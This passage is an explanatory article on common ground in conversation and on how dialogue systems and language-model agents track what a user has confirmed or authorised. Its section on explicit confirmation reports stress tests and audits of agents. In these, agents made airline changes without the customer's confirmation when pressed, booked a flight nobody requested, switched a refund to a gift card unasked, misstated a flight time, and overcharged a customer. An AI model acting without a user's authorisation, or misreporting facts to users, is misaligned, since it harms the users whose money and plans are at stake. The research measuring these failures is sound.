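# How language models track what has been established with a user in dialogue

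## What does it take for something to be established in a conversation?

The common ground of a conversation is what the parties accept for its purposes, each knowing that the other does. Bart Geurts's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024) traces the term to the philosopher Paul Grice's 1967 lectures. Common ground is now a basic notion in pragmatics, the study of how people use language. People rely on it whenever they speak. For example, "She did it" is of no use to listeners unless they and the speaker have already settled who "she" is and what happened. AI assistants built on large language models depend on common ground too. An assistant works from a record that mixes the user's words with its own suggestions and conclusions, and it may book, buy or write something based on that record.

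Suppose a user writes to an assistant that can make and pay for bookings: "I'm planning a dinner for eight on Friday. My sister is flying in for it. The last place we tried was terribly loud." The assistant asks whether the eight include the sister, and the user answers, "Yes, eight with her." The assistant suggests Lupo, a restaurant that has a table at seven, and adds, "They ask for an £80 deposit. I can pay it now with your saved card." The user replies, "Is there parking nearby?"

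| Proposition | Status | Basis in the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The dinner is on Friday | The user stated it | First message |
| The eight guests include the sister | The user confirmed it | The assistant asked, the user said yes |
| The user has a sister | The user presupposed it | "My sister is flying in" |
| The user wants somewhere quiet | The user implied it | The remark about the last place |
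| The dinner is a family occasion | The assistant inferred it | The mention of a sister |
| Lupo asks for a deposit of £80 | The assistant stated it, the user did not dispute it | The assistant's second message |
| The assistant is to pay the deposit from the saved card | The assistant proposed it, the user did not answer | The user asked about parking instead |

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted, as the user does with the sister. The wish for quiet is an implicature, which a speaker suggests without saying and can withdraw without contradiction. For example, the user could have added that everybody loved the noise. The family occasion has weaker support because the user never meant to convey it. The offer to pay is an unacknowledged proposal because the user has neither accepted nor rejected it.

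### Common ground and the context set

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker formalized the idea of common ground. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) first describes it as shared belief: everyone believes a proposition φ, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. But people often talk on the basis of things they do not believe, as when they presume innocence, simplify, or grant a point for the sake of argument. Stalnaker's final definition therefore uses acceptance, which means treating a proposition as true for some reason, whether or not one believes it. A proposition φ is common ground in a group if all members accept φ for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on.

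The context set is the set of possible worlds, complete ways things might be, that fit everything in the common ground. An assertion is a proposal to shrink this set. If C is the context set and the listener goes along with an assertion that p, the new context set is C ∩ p, the worlds in C where p is true. In the dinner exchange, it is open at first whether the party needs eight seats or nine and whether the assistant will pay the deposit, which gives four groups of worlds. The user's "yes, eight with her" removes the two groups with nine seats. The question about parking removes neither of the remaining two. The fact that the assistant made the offer does become common ground at once, because both parties can normally see that an utterance has happened.

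Each party can rely only on its own version of the common ground. Stalnaker works out how these versions relate to the actual common ground for shared belief, and expects the same logic to hold for acceptance. A possible world remains open between the parties if at least one of them takes it to be open, so neither can close a question alone. If the assistant has ruled out every world in which the deposit goes unpaid but the user has not, whether it will be paid remains an open question between them. Stalnaker calls a context defective when the parties' versions differ, and points out that it can be defective while everyone involved believes the versions match.

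### Conversational score and accommodation

The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compares a conversation to a baseball game. The state of a baseball game at any moment is a list of seven numbers (runs for each side, the inning and which half of it, strikes, balls, outs), and the rules fix how play changes them. Lewis gives conversation a similar score, which includes the propositions that the parties presuppose, what is most prominent at the moment, and the limits of what is permissible. Whether a remark is appropriate depends on the score, and each remark changes the score.

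Conversation differs from baseball in one way, and Lewis built his best-known rule on that difference. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has made a mistake, and his walking does not create the missing fourth ball. But if someone says something that requires a presupposition that was not already there, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, "provided that nobody objects". Lewis calls this accommodation, and says it holds other things being equal and within certain limits, which he does not specify.

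This is ordinary between people. In Stalnaker's example, Alice excuses herself from a meeting by telling Bob, "I have to pick up my sister at the airport." Bob didn't know she had a sister. But once she has spoken, both can see that she takes her having one to be common ground, and Bob has every reason to believe it, because people know whether they have sisters. So it becomes common ground. Alice could foresee this, so she didn't need to tell Bob separately that she has a sister. The assistant in the dinner exchange is right to treat the user's sister in the same way.

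Some linguists distrusted the idea of accommodation. Gerald Gazdar objected that if a theory invokes accommodation whenever a presupposition is new, it treats most ordinary conversation as a special case, and no example could count against the theory. Stalnaker answers that accommodation is ordinary, because people constantly update what they take for granted as events happen in front of them, and someone speaking is one such event.

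His account also sets some of the limits on accommodation that Lewis left open. If a daughter tells her father that she and her fiancé are about to move to Seattle, and he did not know she was engaged, she has treated as background something he would want to discuss. Accommodation can fail when the listener cannot tell what he would have to take for granted, as when a speaker points vaguely at a group of women and says "she". It can also lead a listener to accept, for the purposes of the conversation, something he knows is false. If Alice refers to "the man drinking a martini" and Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, he may let it pass because correcting her would hold up the conversation.

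Suppose the assistant later writes, "With the deposit you approved, the table is safe." The sentence presupposes that the user approved a deposit. If the user doesn't object, Lewis's rule, as he states it, would add the approval to the score. But the reasoning that justified accommodation in Alice's case does not apply here. Bob could rely on Alice because she was the authority on her own family. Here the user is the authority on what they have approved, so the assistant's presupposition gives them no reason to believe they approved the deposit. A user who knows better may still say nothing, for Bob's reason or through inattention. Researchers have tested the reverse case, examining whether language models object to a user's false presupposition or go along with it.

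### Contributions and grounding

Lewis and Stalnaker mostly assume that the listener has heard and understood. In *Contributing to Discourse* (1989), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer object that this leaves out half of what people do in conversation, since most theories let a speaker add to the common ground alone, by uttering the right sentence at the right time. Stalnaker wrote in 1978 that the content of an assertion enters the common ground unless somebody rejects it. But if Ann says "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job, Bob may mishear this as "She's sleeping", think she means Diane, or think Connie is leaving her husband. He rejects nothing, so he and Ann continue with different understandings of what she said.

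In Clark and Schaefer's contribution model, a contribution is something two people do together, like shaking hands. It has two phases. In the presentation phase, A puts an utterance forward for B to consider. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence of having understood it, and A takes note of that evidence. Both are trying to reach the grounding criterion, which is the mutual belief that B has understood what A meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Grounding is the process of reaching that belief. In one of their recordings, A asks how much time Norman gets off. B says "pardon", A repeats the question, and B answers, "oh, only Friday and Monday". If B had replied "about six hundred pounds a month", A would have learned that B had misunderstood the question. Neither can be sure that A has succeeded in asking the question until A hears B's answer and does not challenge it.

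"Acceptance" in the name of the second phase means taking an utterance as understood, so B can accept a claim in this sense and then dispute it.

Clark and Schaefer rank the evidence that a listener can give, roughly from weakest to strongest. For the assistant's offer to pay the deposit, the five kinds would look like this:

- Continued attention: the user goes on listening. Across a table one can see this; in a text chat one cannot.
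- A relevant next contribution: the user asks whether the deposit is refundable.
- Acknowledgement: the user writes "I see".
- Demonstration: the user shows what they took the offer to mean, for example "so £80 would leave my account today".
- Display: the user repeats some or all of the words, "£80, saved card".

How much evidence is enough depends on what is at stake. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that people look for positive signs of understanding, because if they relied on the absence of trouble, they would accept a great deal with little justification. Clark and Schaefer note that callers to directory enquiries and their operators set a high standard for names and numbers, where one wrong digit would make the number useless. By the same reasoning, a payment needs stronger evidence than a remark about noise. But speakers also try to limit the total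 work that both of them put into each contribution, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. Every additional question adds to that work, so assistants also have to weigh the extra work when deciding whether to ask.

Sometimes a contribution fails. In another recording, a man describes one of his pupils and his companion asks for the boy's name, but the man goes on to talk about his other pupils and the companion drops the matter. Clark and Schaefer conclude that there is no evidence that the companion succeeded in asking anything. What comes next can complete a speaker's contribution only if it is relevant to that contribution.

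Relevance can be hard to judge. In *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, the computer scientist David Traum considers the model as a design for software and asks how to tell a next contribution that shows understanding from "mere obliviousness", where the speaker would have said the same thing if the earlier utterance had never occurred. He also doubts the ranking, since repeating someone's words shows only that one has heard them, while a paraphrase shows some grasp of the meaning. By his test for obliviousness, "Is there parking nearby?" shows that the user has taken in the suggestion of Lupo, because the question makes sense only as a response to it. The question is no evidence that the user noticed the offer, because it would have made just as much sense if the assistant had never mentioned a deposit.

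Traum had a further difficulty with the model. A participant in the middle of a conversation often cannot tell whether a presentation is finished until the next person speaks, which makes it awkward to use as a guide to what to do next. His own scheme therefore gives each utterance a function as it arrives. These functions are the grounding acts, and Mohapatra, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Grounding*, list the seven of them:

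- initiate: put forward new information;
- continue: add to one's own previous act;
- acknowledge: show that one has taken the information in;
- repair: correct or complete something in a way that changes how the listener will understand it;
- request repair: ask for such a correction or clarification;
- request acknowledgement: try to get the listener to respond;
- cancel: abandon the item ungrounded.

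The settled question about the guests fits the scheme. The user initiates with "a dinner for eight", the assistant requests a repair, the user supplies it, and the assistant acknowledges by looking for a table of that size. Mohapatra and colleagues had two annotators apply the acts to about 10,000 utterances from people trying to meet in a virtual building or find differences between two pictures. The annotators agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.81 for one collection and 0.78 for the other), so people can make these distinctions fairly consistently.

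They also graded how firmly each item was grounded. Repeating it back counted as high, using it or saying "okay" as medium, and moving on to another topic as low. They did not count moving on as an acknowledgement if the previous utterance called for a response, as a question or an instruction does. An offer to spend the user's money surely calls for a response, so on this scheme the parking question leaves the offer open. The approach is still current. *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, a 2026 ESSLLI summer-school course, covers grounding acts and how large language models ground differently from people.

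### Understanding, accepting, believing and authorising

The contribution model concerns only understanding. A user can understand a statement without accepting it for the conversation, accept it without believing it, and believe it without authorising anyone to act on it. Evidence that a user has done one of these things is often poor evidence that they have done another.

The computational linguist Marilyn Walker has studied the step from understanding a proposal to accepting it, in the sense of agreeing to it. In *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, Walker (1992) observed that a speaker cannot simply assume that the other party will accept a proposal, yet people solving problems together often give no explicit sign either way. In *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, which uses calls to a radio programme on financial advice, Walker (1996) argues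 that "uh huh", a repetition or a paraphrase asserts only understanding. Acceptance is an implicature of such replies, and the speaker may have to give it up later.

A listener's lack of objection is a reason to infer agreement if two conditions hold. First, the listener must have a recognised first chance, just after a statement or proposal, to express an attitude to it. Second, the parties must be following what Walker calls the collaborative principle, under which anyone who detects a discrepancy in belief must give evidence of it as soon as possible. The inference is weaker when a user skims a long answer, because they may not have noticed a discrepancy to report.

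A reply can also reject part of what was said without contradicting it, so a program that looked only for contradictions would miss some rejections. In one of Walker's examples, A says "There's a man in the garage" and B replies "There's something in the garage." By confirming less than A said, B suggests that it is not a man. Similarly, if the assistant had proposed to book Lupo for seven and pay the deposit, and the user had replied "Seven at Lupo is fine", the user might have been approving the booking but not the deposit.

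People in a conversation can accept something without believing it, or believe it without accepting it. Bob accepts the martini without believing in it. In the reverse case, a driver stopped for speeding mentions being in a hurry and asks whether he and the officer could settle the matter on the spot. Both know that he is offering a bribe, and each knows that the other knows, but neither is prepared to treat it as said. Stalnaker has described such cases as mutual belief that stays outside the common ground. Geurts replies that this contradicts Stalnaker's own definition, under which the parties mutually accept anything they mutually believe.

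Authorising differs from the other three because it changes what someone may do. The user may understand that Lupo takes a deposit, accept it as a fact about the restaurant and believe it, and still not want to pay. The context set has trouble representing this difference. Geurts points out that if the common ground is only a set of worlds, a promise to mow the lawn has the same effect as a statement that one will mow it, since both remove the worlds with the uncut lawn. Theorists have dealt with commands by adding a separate to-do list. Lewis had made permission a separate component of the score. He imagines a master and a slave, with a boundary around what the slave may do. When the master tells the slave something about the boundary, it shifts to make what he said true. The slave cannot shift it by saying that some course of action is now permitted. By the same rule, an assistant does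 not obtain approval for a payment by describing it as approved.

### Shared beliefs and public commitments

The driver's hint bears on an older disagreement about what common ground consists of. Grice's followers, including Stalnaker, define it in terms of states of mind. Another tradition defines it in terms of public commitments. A person who has made a statement to someone can be held to it, whatever the person privately thinks. Geurts belongs to this tradition, as does the philosopher C. L. Hamblin. Geurts counts Hamblin's *Imperatives* (1987) among the theories that cover commitments to act as well as commitments to the truth of a statement. On this view, the driver has made an offer known without being committed to it.

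Geurts writes Cxy(p) for "x is committed to y to the truth of p". Suppose Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof, and Barney asks, "Are you sure?" With Fred as x and Barney as y, Barney recognises Fred's commitment, which is Cyx(Cxy(p)), but does not take it on himself, which would be Cyx(p). They share the commitment only when both Cxy(p) and Cyx(p) hold, and this is what people ordinarily mean by agreeing. Geurts adds the principle that x cannot be committed to y unless y recognises the commitment, so if Cxy(p), then Cyx(Cxy(p)). From this he derives that a shared commitment is automatically mutual at every level. The belief view is harder to defend here, because mutual belief at every level requires people to hold endless beliefs about each other's beliefs. Some theorists take this infinite structure for granted, while others dismiss it as psychologically absurd.

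The two views treat silence differently. If common ground is shared belief, silence is evidence of what someone thinks, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often someone who disagreed would have spoken up. Suppose an assistant offers to pay a deposit and the user doesn't respond to the offer. If users who want the deposit paid are as likely to ignore the offer as users who don't, the silence gives the assistant no evidence of what the user wants. An assistant that knew the user's habits well might still guess correctly, but its conclusion would not be common ground, because the user would not know the assistant had reached it.

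If common ground is shared commitment, the question is whether the silence counted as doing something. Geurts draws on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's observation that the person who receives a promise must do "something of an accepting". This need not involve words, but "I hear you" is not enough. He grants that people often take acceptance for granted without any overt sign, so silence can establish things on this view too, depending on the kind of move that came before. People commonly treat letting a statement stand as going along with it, so the £80 figure may reasonably become common ground. Offers and proposals, however, are among the utterances that Clark and Schaefer list as making an acceptance or a rejection the expected next turn, and when neither comes, a response is still expected.

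People who write to each other know that sending a message is not enough to establish a plan. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes Don, who has emailed Michael a plan to meet at a restaurant. If Michael doesn't reply, Don may phone him, because he does not assume that Michael will be there.

Geurts thinks that the two views complement each other, since mutual belief and mutual commitment normally go together. The deposit has the same status on both views, but they differ on what would change it. On the shared-belief view, the deposit could in principle become established if the assistant learned enough about the user, as long as the user knew what the assistant had learned and what it had inferred from that. On the commitment view, the user has to say or do something that commits them. Even "go ahead" would be enough, and so would "book it"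 if both parties know that Lupo will not hold a table without the deposit.

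## How do dialogue systems record what a user has confirmed?

Systems that book tables or look up trains usually keep a dialogue state, a record of what the user wants. It pairs slots, such as "area", with values, such as "north". Designers normally choose the slots in advance and list them in an ontology, along with the domains the system covers (restaurants, hotels, taxis) and often the values each slot can take. After every turn, a component called a tracker updates the state, which the system uses to decide what to do next.

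Partway through the dinner exchange, the state might be day = Friday, people = 8, name = Lupo. The user stated the day, confirmed the number of people and has only asked about parking near Lupo, but all three look the same in the record. The deposit would not appear unless a designer had included a slot for it. Even then, the slot would be empty both before the assistant offered to pay the deposit and after the user ignored the offer.

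### Probabilities in spoken systems

Early telephone systems had a more basic problem, which was that they often misheard. A speech recogniser would return several guesses at what the caller had said, with a score for each. Researchers therefore had systems keep a belief state b, which gives a probability b(g) to every goal g that the caller might have. Suppose the system takes an action a, such as asking a question, and the recogniser then returns an observation o. The new probability of a goal g′ is

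b′(g′) = k · P(o | g′, a) · Σ P(g′ | g, a) · b(g)

where the sum runs over all the earlier goals g. The sum carries the old beliefs forward and allows for callers who change their minds. P(o | g′, a) is the probability of that observation if g′ is what the caller wants, and k scales the results so that they add up to 1. The formula comes from partially observable Markov decision processes, a mathematical framework for choosing actions when one cannot observe the state of things directly.

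Suppose a caller on a noisy street has asked for a restaurant, and the system gives the north a probability of 0.5, the south 0.4 and the east 0.1. It asks, "Did you say the north?" and the recogniser returns "yes". Assume that this happens with probability 0.9 if the caller wants the north and 0.1 if not, because the recogniser sometimes mistakes a "no" for a "yes". If callers do not change their minds between turns, the update looks like this:

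| Area | Before | Probability of "yes" | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| South | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| East | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.5, so k is 2, and the doubtful value rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

In an explicit confirmation, the system uses a turn to ask whether a value is right, as in "Did you say the north?" In an implicit confirmation, it includes the value in its next question, such as "What kind of food would you like in the north?", and treats an answer without a correction as evidence that the value is right. Suppose the system considers the north and the south equally likely, and the caller answers "Italian". Callers who want the north will nearly always just answer, say with probability 0.9. Some who want the south will also just answer, because they did not notice the mistake or did not know they could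 interrupt. If they do so with probability 0.3, the probability of the north rises from 0.5 to only 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75.

Implicit confirmation saves a turn, so a common design accepted values with high confidence scores, confirmed those with middling scores implicitly, and asked explicitly about the rest. But the belief state holds the probability that the caller wants each value, and a "yes" is only one way to raise that probability. If nine in ten callers want the north, the system can give the north a probability of 0.9 before the caller has spoken.

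### Tracking challenges and joint goal accuracy

The Dialog State Tracking Challenges, which began in 2013, gave research groups the same recorded conversations to compare their trackers. The first used calls to a bus information service in Pittsburgh, and the next two used conversations about restaurants and other places in Cambridge. The organisers measured accuracy, meaning whether a tracker's most probable value was right, and also how good its probabilities were. One of their measures, L2, adds up the squared differences between the tracker's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right value and 0 for the others, so lower is better. If the caller above does want the north, the belief before the "yes" scores 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42, and the belief after it scores about 0.017. Accuracy is the same both times because the north already had the highest probability before the "yes".

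MultiWOZ, released in 2018, shifted attention to longer, written conversations. It contains more than 10,000 of them, each between a person playing the customer and another playing the system. Typed text has no speech recogniser scores, and most trackers built for MultiWOZ report a single value for each slot.

The usual measure on MultiWOZ is joint goal accuracy. *TripPy* (Heck, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the share of turns in which every slot has the correct value. Slots that the conversation has not yet filled must be empty, so a turn counts as incorrect if the tracker fills a slot too early.

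In a four-turn conversation, a user asks for somewhere cheap, answers the question "Would the north suit you?", asks for Italian food, and then asks for a table for two. Tracker A fills in the area from the user's answer. Tracker B doesn't use the answer. It fills in "north" as soon as the area comes up, because most people in its training data wanted the north. Both trackers fill in everything else correctly.

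| User's answer about the north | Tracker A | Tracker B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 4 of 4 turns correct | 4 of 4 turns correct |
| "No, the south" | 4 of 4 turns correct | 1 of 4 turns correct |

When the user answers "yes", Tracker B's guess gets the same score as a confirmed value, and neither the score nor the state shows that it was a guess. Tracker B will do worse over many conversations, because some users want the south. The measure is also strict. In the second row, Tracker B ends the conversation with three of its four slots right, but it fails every turn from the second onwards because the mistake stays in the state.

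### Values that the system offered

People often accept a suggestion without repeating it. If a system lists three hotels and the user replies "Any of those is ok", the user's message contains no value for a tracker to extract. TripPy, the tracker that Heck and colleagues built, handles this by choosing among three places to copy a value from:

- the user's own words, as with "Friday";
- a "system inform memory", which holds the values that the system has just mentioned;
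- another slot, as when a user orders a taxi "to the restaurant".

For each slot at each turn, a classifier called a slot gate picks one of these sources, or decides that the user has given no value or does not care. Heck and colleagues use the memory when the user does not name a value but "positively refers" to one the system mentioned. If the dinner guest had replied "That one sounds good", TripPy should copy "Lupo" from the memory.

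A version that could only extract words from the current turn reached a joint goal accuracy of 42.6% on MultiWOZ 2.1, and adding the other two sources raised it to 49.2%. With further changes, such as reading the earlier conversation, the full system reached 55.3%, two points above the previous best. While processing a turn, TripPy distinguishes a value the user gave from one the user accepted, and its gate computes a probability for each option, but it records only the value in the dialogue state.

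The gate learned from MultiWOZ's labels, but the annotators who wrote them sometimes disagreed about what counts as accepting an offer. If a system recommends a restaurant and the user asks for its postcode, one annotator may record the restaurant as the user's choice, while another may wait for a booking. This was one of many inconsistencies that led to repeated corrections. MultiWOZ 2.1 changed more than 32% of the state labels in 2019, and version 2.2 corrected errors in a further 17.3% of utterances a year later. Version 2.4 removed many values that only the system had mentioned, because annotators disagreed about whether to include them. It made an exception for the name of a recommended place, which belongs in the state if the user asks for more information about the place.

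Under that rule, the system records Lupo when the user asks, "Is there parking nearby?" That is reasonable for a system that has to identify which restaurant the user means, but the entry would be a poor basis for a booking, because people ask about parking to decide whether to book.

### Language models as trackers

An assistant built on a language model often has no separate tracker. It reads the conversation so far and, when it acts, writes a tool call, such as an instruction to cancel a reservation with a given number. The call's arguments serve the same purpose as slots and values, but the model fills them in only when it writes the call.

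Models seem to rarely invent these values outright. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) examined 424 customer-service conversations handled by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all models from 2024 or 2025. Another model judged whether the arguments of each tool call could be traced to the conversation. The average scores were between 98 and 99 out of 100.

Models sometimes give users wrong information, so a user may say "yes" to something other than what the system does. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) checked whether agents reported prices, times and other data accurately. GPT-5 reported all of it accurately in 99% of airline conversations, Kimi-K2-Thinking in 91% and Mistral-Large-3 in 45%. In one case, Kimi told a customer that an 11 pm flight left at 5 pm, and the customer confirmed the change believing this. The tool call contained the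 right flight, so the error would not appear in a record of slots and values. In another case, a customer agreed to pay $69 and Mistral charged $209.

A tool call also has no place to record uncertainty. One can estimate a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the words it writes, or by asking it how sure it is. But like the old belief state, this estimate usually reflects how likely a value is to be right, not whether the user has agreed to it.

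Some recent designs therefore store the status of each item directly. The ESSLLI course describes a graph of the conversation in which an item can be explicitly grounded, implicitly grounded or ungrounded. Anything linked to an explicitly grounded item also counts as grounded unless contrary evidence appears. *Using Machine Mental Imagery for Representing Common Ground in Situated Dialogue* (Mohapatra, Romary and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that sketches the scene two people are describing to each other. Black outlines mark objects the speakers have confirmed, red outlines mark confirmed objects whose position is still open, and blue outlines mark assumptions nobody has confirmed. Intentions and denials go into written notes because they are hard to draw. Models answered questions about the conversation better with a running record like this than when they reread the whole dialogue,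 and they did best with pictures and text together.

The accuracy of these records depends on how well the model judges each reply. In 2024 experiments covered by the ESSLLI course, GPT-3.5 easily confused implicit grounding with requests for clarification, since both can be questions, like the one about parking.

### Rules that require an explicit "yes"

For actions with consequences, designers can go back to asking for explicit confirmation, as the telephone systems did. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test in which a language model plays a customer and an agent serves it, using tools that read and change a company's database. The agent must follow a written policy, which in the airline tasks requires it to list the details of any database change and get an explicit "yes" before making it.

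τ-bench's scoring does not check whether the customer confirmed an action before the agent took it. The reward is r = r_action × r_output. The first factor is 1 if the database ends up exactly as it should, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, so neither depends on when the customer said "yes". Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without confirmation and still get full marks. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), lets each task combine several kinds of check, including a plain-language description of something that must have happened in the conversation. Such a check could cover confirmations, but according to Sharma and colleagues, the benchmark's scoring does not assess them.

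In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) measured how often agents make changes without the user's confirmation. The benchmark's simulated customers normally say yes readily, and with them Claude Haiku 5.5 made every change directly after an explicit "yes" across all 50 airline tasks. Sikaroudi then told the customers to be in a hurry. The first time the agent asked them to confirm a change, they had to push back, for example with "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking", and they could say "yes" only if the agent asked again. Under this pressure, GPT-4.1 made an unconfirmed change in 13 of 50 tasks (26%), and Haiku 5.5 did so in 29 of 128 task runs (23%).

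In the first of the Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full reward. But unconfirmed changes can do harm. One customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and pushed back when GPT-4.1 asked for confirmation. The agent then made a new booking the customer had never requested.

These rates come from one domain, two models and a scenario designed to provoke the failure, so they do not show how often it happens to real customers. In a short run, the larger Claude Opus 5.5 made no unconfirmed changes, but the customers were cooperative. The airline's rule is also stricter than ordinary consent. A customer who has just heard the details of a change and says "just do it" has arguably authorised it. But other changes followed messages that confirmed nothing, such as a user ID or a choice of payment method.

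Wider audits find many more violations, but their totals include breaches other than skipped confirmation. Cao and colleagues found that 27% to 78% of the successes they examined, depending on the model and domain, involved some breach, including misstated policies and unanswered questions. Sharma and colleagues found a breach of procedure in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet conversations that received full reward. The most common was sending the customer a message and calling a tool at the same time. The success rates also call for some caution, because Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

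Sikaroudi also built an agent whose software enforces confirmation. The software tracks only whether the customer's latest message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah", and blocks every tool that changes the database if it does not. This agent made no unconfirmed changes, but the design guaranteed that result because the study used the same test to measure confirmation. Compared with the standard agent, it passed fewer tasks with Haiku (105 against 112 of 128) and more with GPT-4.1 (22 against 20 of 50), but neither difference was statistically significant.

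The software records that the customer said "yes" but not what the "yes" was about. As Sikaroudi points out, it would accept "yes, but not that one". In the conversation about the 11 pm flight, the customer had asked for any refund to go to a travel certificate and replied "Yes, please proceed" to the agent's summary. The airline's system later rejected the certificate, and Kimi switched to a gift card without asking. The software would miss this too, because the customer's latest message still contained a "yes". The judging instructions of *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, are closer to what the case requires. They count an irreversible change as a violation if the agent makes it without a clear sign that the user wants "that specific action", even if it tells the user afterwards.

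## Can models tell what a speaker accepted from what was only implied?

A language model might be able to tell what a user said "yes" to if it can follow what each party to the conversation believes and has agreed to. Researchers usually test this by giving a model a transcript of a conversation between two people and asking what one or both of them were thinking.

### Labelling each speaker's beliefs

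In *Finding Common Ground*, Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2023) built what they believe was the first collection of conversations labelled for common ground. They used recordings of unscripted talk between close friends and relatives, and broke each utterance into the propositions it raised. For each proposition, annotators noted whether each speaker took it to be certainly true, possibly true or certainly false, or expressed no belief about it. They also noted whether the proposition had just entered the common ground, was already there, or had been rejected. They labelled each speaker's version of the common ground separately, since the two can differ.

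In one conversation, A asks, "And now are you not smoking?" and B replies, "No. I am smoking." The labels for the proposition "B is now not smoking" change as follows:

| | A's belief | B's belief | Common ground, in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After A's question | None expressed | Certainly false | No label yet |
| After B's reply | Certainly false | Certainly false | Rejected |

B knows from the start that the proposition is false, but it counts as rejected only after the reply, because until then A does not know what B believes, and B knows this.

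People don't dispute most of what they hear, so a model can score well on conversation data while missing the exceptions. In the conversation that Markowska and colleagues kept for testing, about three quarters of the common-ground labels were "just added". They trained FLAN-T5, a small language model, to predict the labels. One version got 79% of them right, but its F1 score for rejected propositions, which combines how many it found with how many of its finds were correct, was only 16 out of 100. When they also told the model what each speaker believed, that score rose to 99.5, so the main difficulty was working out the beliefs rather than combining them. For example, when A asked B when B sleeps, a model trained to predict beliefs treated "B sleeps" as merely possible, although A took it for granted in asking.

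In *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours*, Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues (2024) turned these labels into Common-ToM, a set of 7,374 yes/no questions that tests theory of mind, the ability to understand what others think. A first-order question asks what A believes, a second-order question asks what B thinks A believes, and a third-order question adds one more step. The right answer to "Is A certain that B still smokes?" changes from no to yes when B replies.

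GPT-4 answered 63.4% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. Two graduate students got 80% on a sample of 60 questions. The best system scored 71%. It first predicted what each speaker believed, then used rules to derive its answers. This gave it an advantage, because the researchers had used the same rules to produce the answer key.

Correct answers to single questions were also weak evidence that a model had a consistent picture of the speakers. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered 61% of the questions correctly, but it got every question right for only 20% of propositions. After training on the other conversations, its accuracy rose by only three points, but the share of propositions for which it got every question right rose to 61%. All the test questions come from one conversation and the models date from 2023, so the scores are a poor guide to what current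 models can do.

The models in this test could not know whether B smoked, so their own knowledge could not interfere with their answers. But users also state beliefs that a model knows to be false. If a user writes, "I believe Sydney is the capital of Australia", the model should recognise that the user believes this without accepting it as true. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) describes KaBLE, a benchmark by Suzgun and colleagues that tests this distinction. Some of its tasks require a model to confirm a belief stated in the first person, and others require it to confirm the belief of a third person, such as Mary or James. Each task has separate scores for true and false statements. A model that ignores what the person said and answers from its own knowledge will score lower on the false ones.

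### Two people with different maps

Sometimes two people disagree about what they have settled and neither notices. Such cases are rare in ordinary talk and hard to label, since nobody mentions them. The HCRC Map Task, a collection of 128 conversations published in 1991, was designed to make them more likely. One person, the giver, describes a route, and the other, the follower, draws it on their own map. Neither can see the other's map, and the maps differ. Some landmarks are missing from one map, some have different names, and some appear twice on the giver's map but once on the follower's.

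For every mention of a landmark, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, recorded which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener took it to be. GPT-5 did the labelling. It had to decide, in this order:

- whether the speaker was only asking if the other person had such a landmark;
- whether the dialogue gave enough evidence of how the listener took the mention;
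- whether the listener dealt with it without signalling trouble, as "Pardon?" would;
- whether the listener connected it with a particular landmark;
- whether the listener had to imagine that landmark because their own map lacked it.

A mention counts as aligned if the listener connected it with the landmark the speaker had in mind, misunderstood if the listener connected it with a different landmark, and pending if the listener did not connect it with any. Of the 13,077 mentions, 72.1% were aligned, 26.0% were pending and 1.8% were misunderstood.

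In one conversation, the giver has two places called "vast meadow" and the follower has only the upper one. The giver mentions a meadow, meaning the lower one. The follower asks whether it is a vast meadow, and the giver confirms. They now have different meadows in mind, but because of the confirmation, both believe they agree. Stalnaker calls this kind of context defective. A dialogue state with a slot for the landmark would have recorded "vast meadow" as a confirmed value.

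The follower then places the meadow just below the blacksmith's, the giver goes along with this, and for a while they both mean the upper meadow. Later the giver mentions a vast meadow again, meaning the lower one, and the follower cannot find it. Landmarks that appeared twice on the giver's map led to misunderstanding in 12% of mentions, compared with 0.2% for landmarks that were the same on both maps.

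One of the researchers checked GPT-5's labels for 504 mentions and found at least one error in 28 mentions (5.6%). The most common type of error was about whether the listener had connected the mention with a landmark. GPT-5 typically missed the connection when the listener showed it only indirectly, such as by using the landmark in a later remark.

GPT-5 also missed a much larger misunderstanding, which began when the giver mistook the finish for the start and lasted for nearly half the conversation. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to an "omniscient bias". GPT-5 had a list of the landmarks on both maps, so it overestimated how much each person knew about the other's map and treated the contradictions between them as noise.

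### When models know what could be shared

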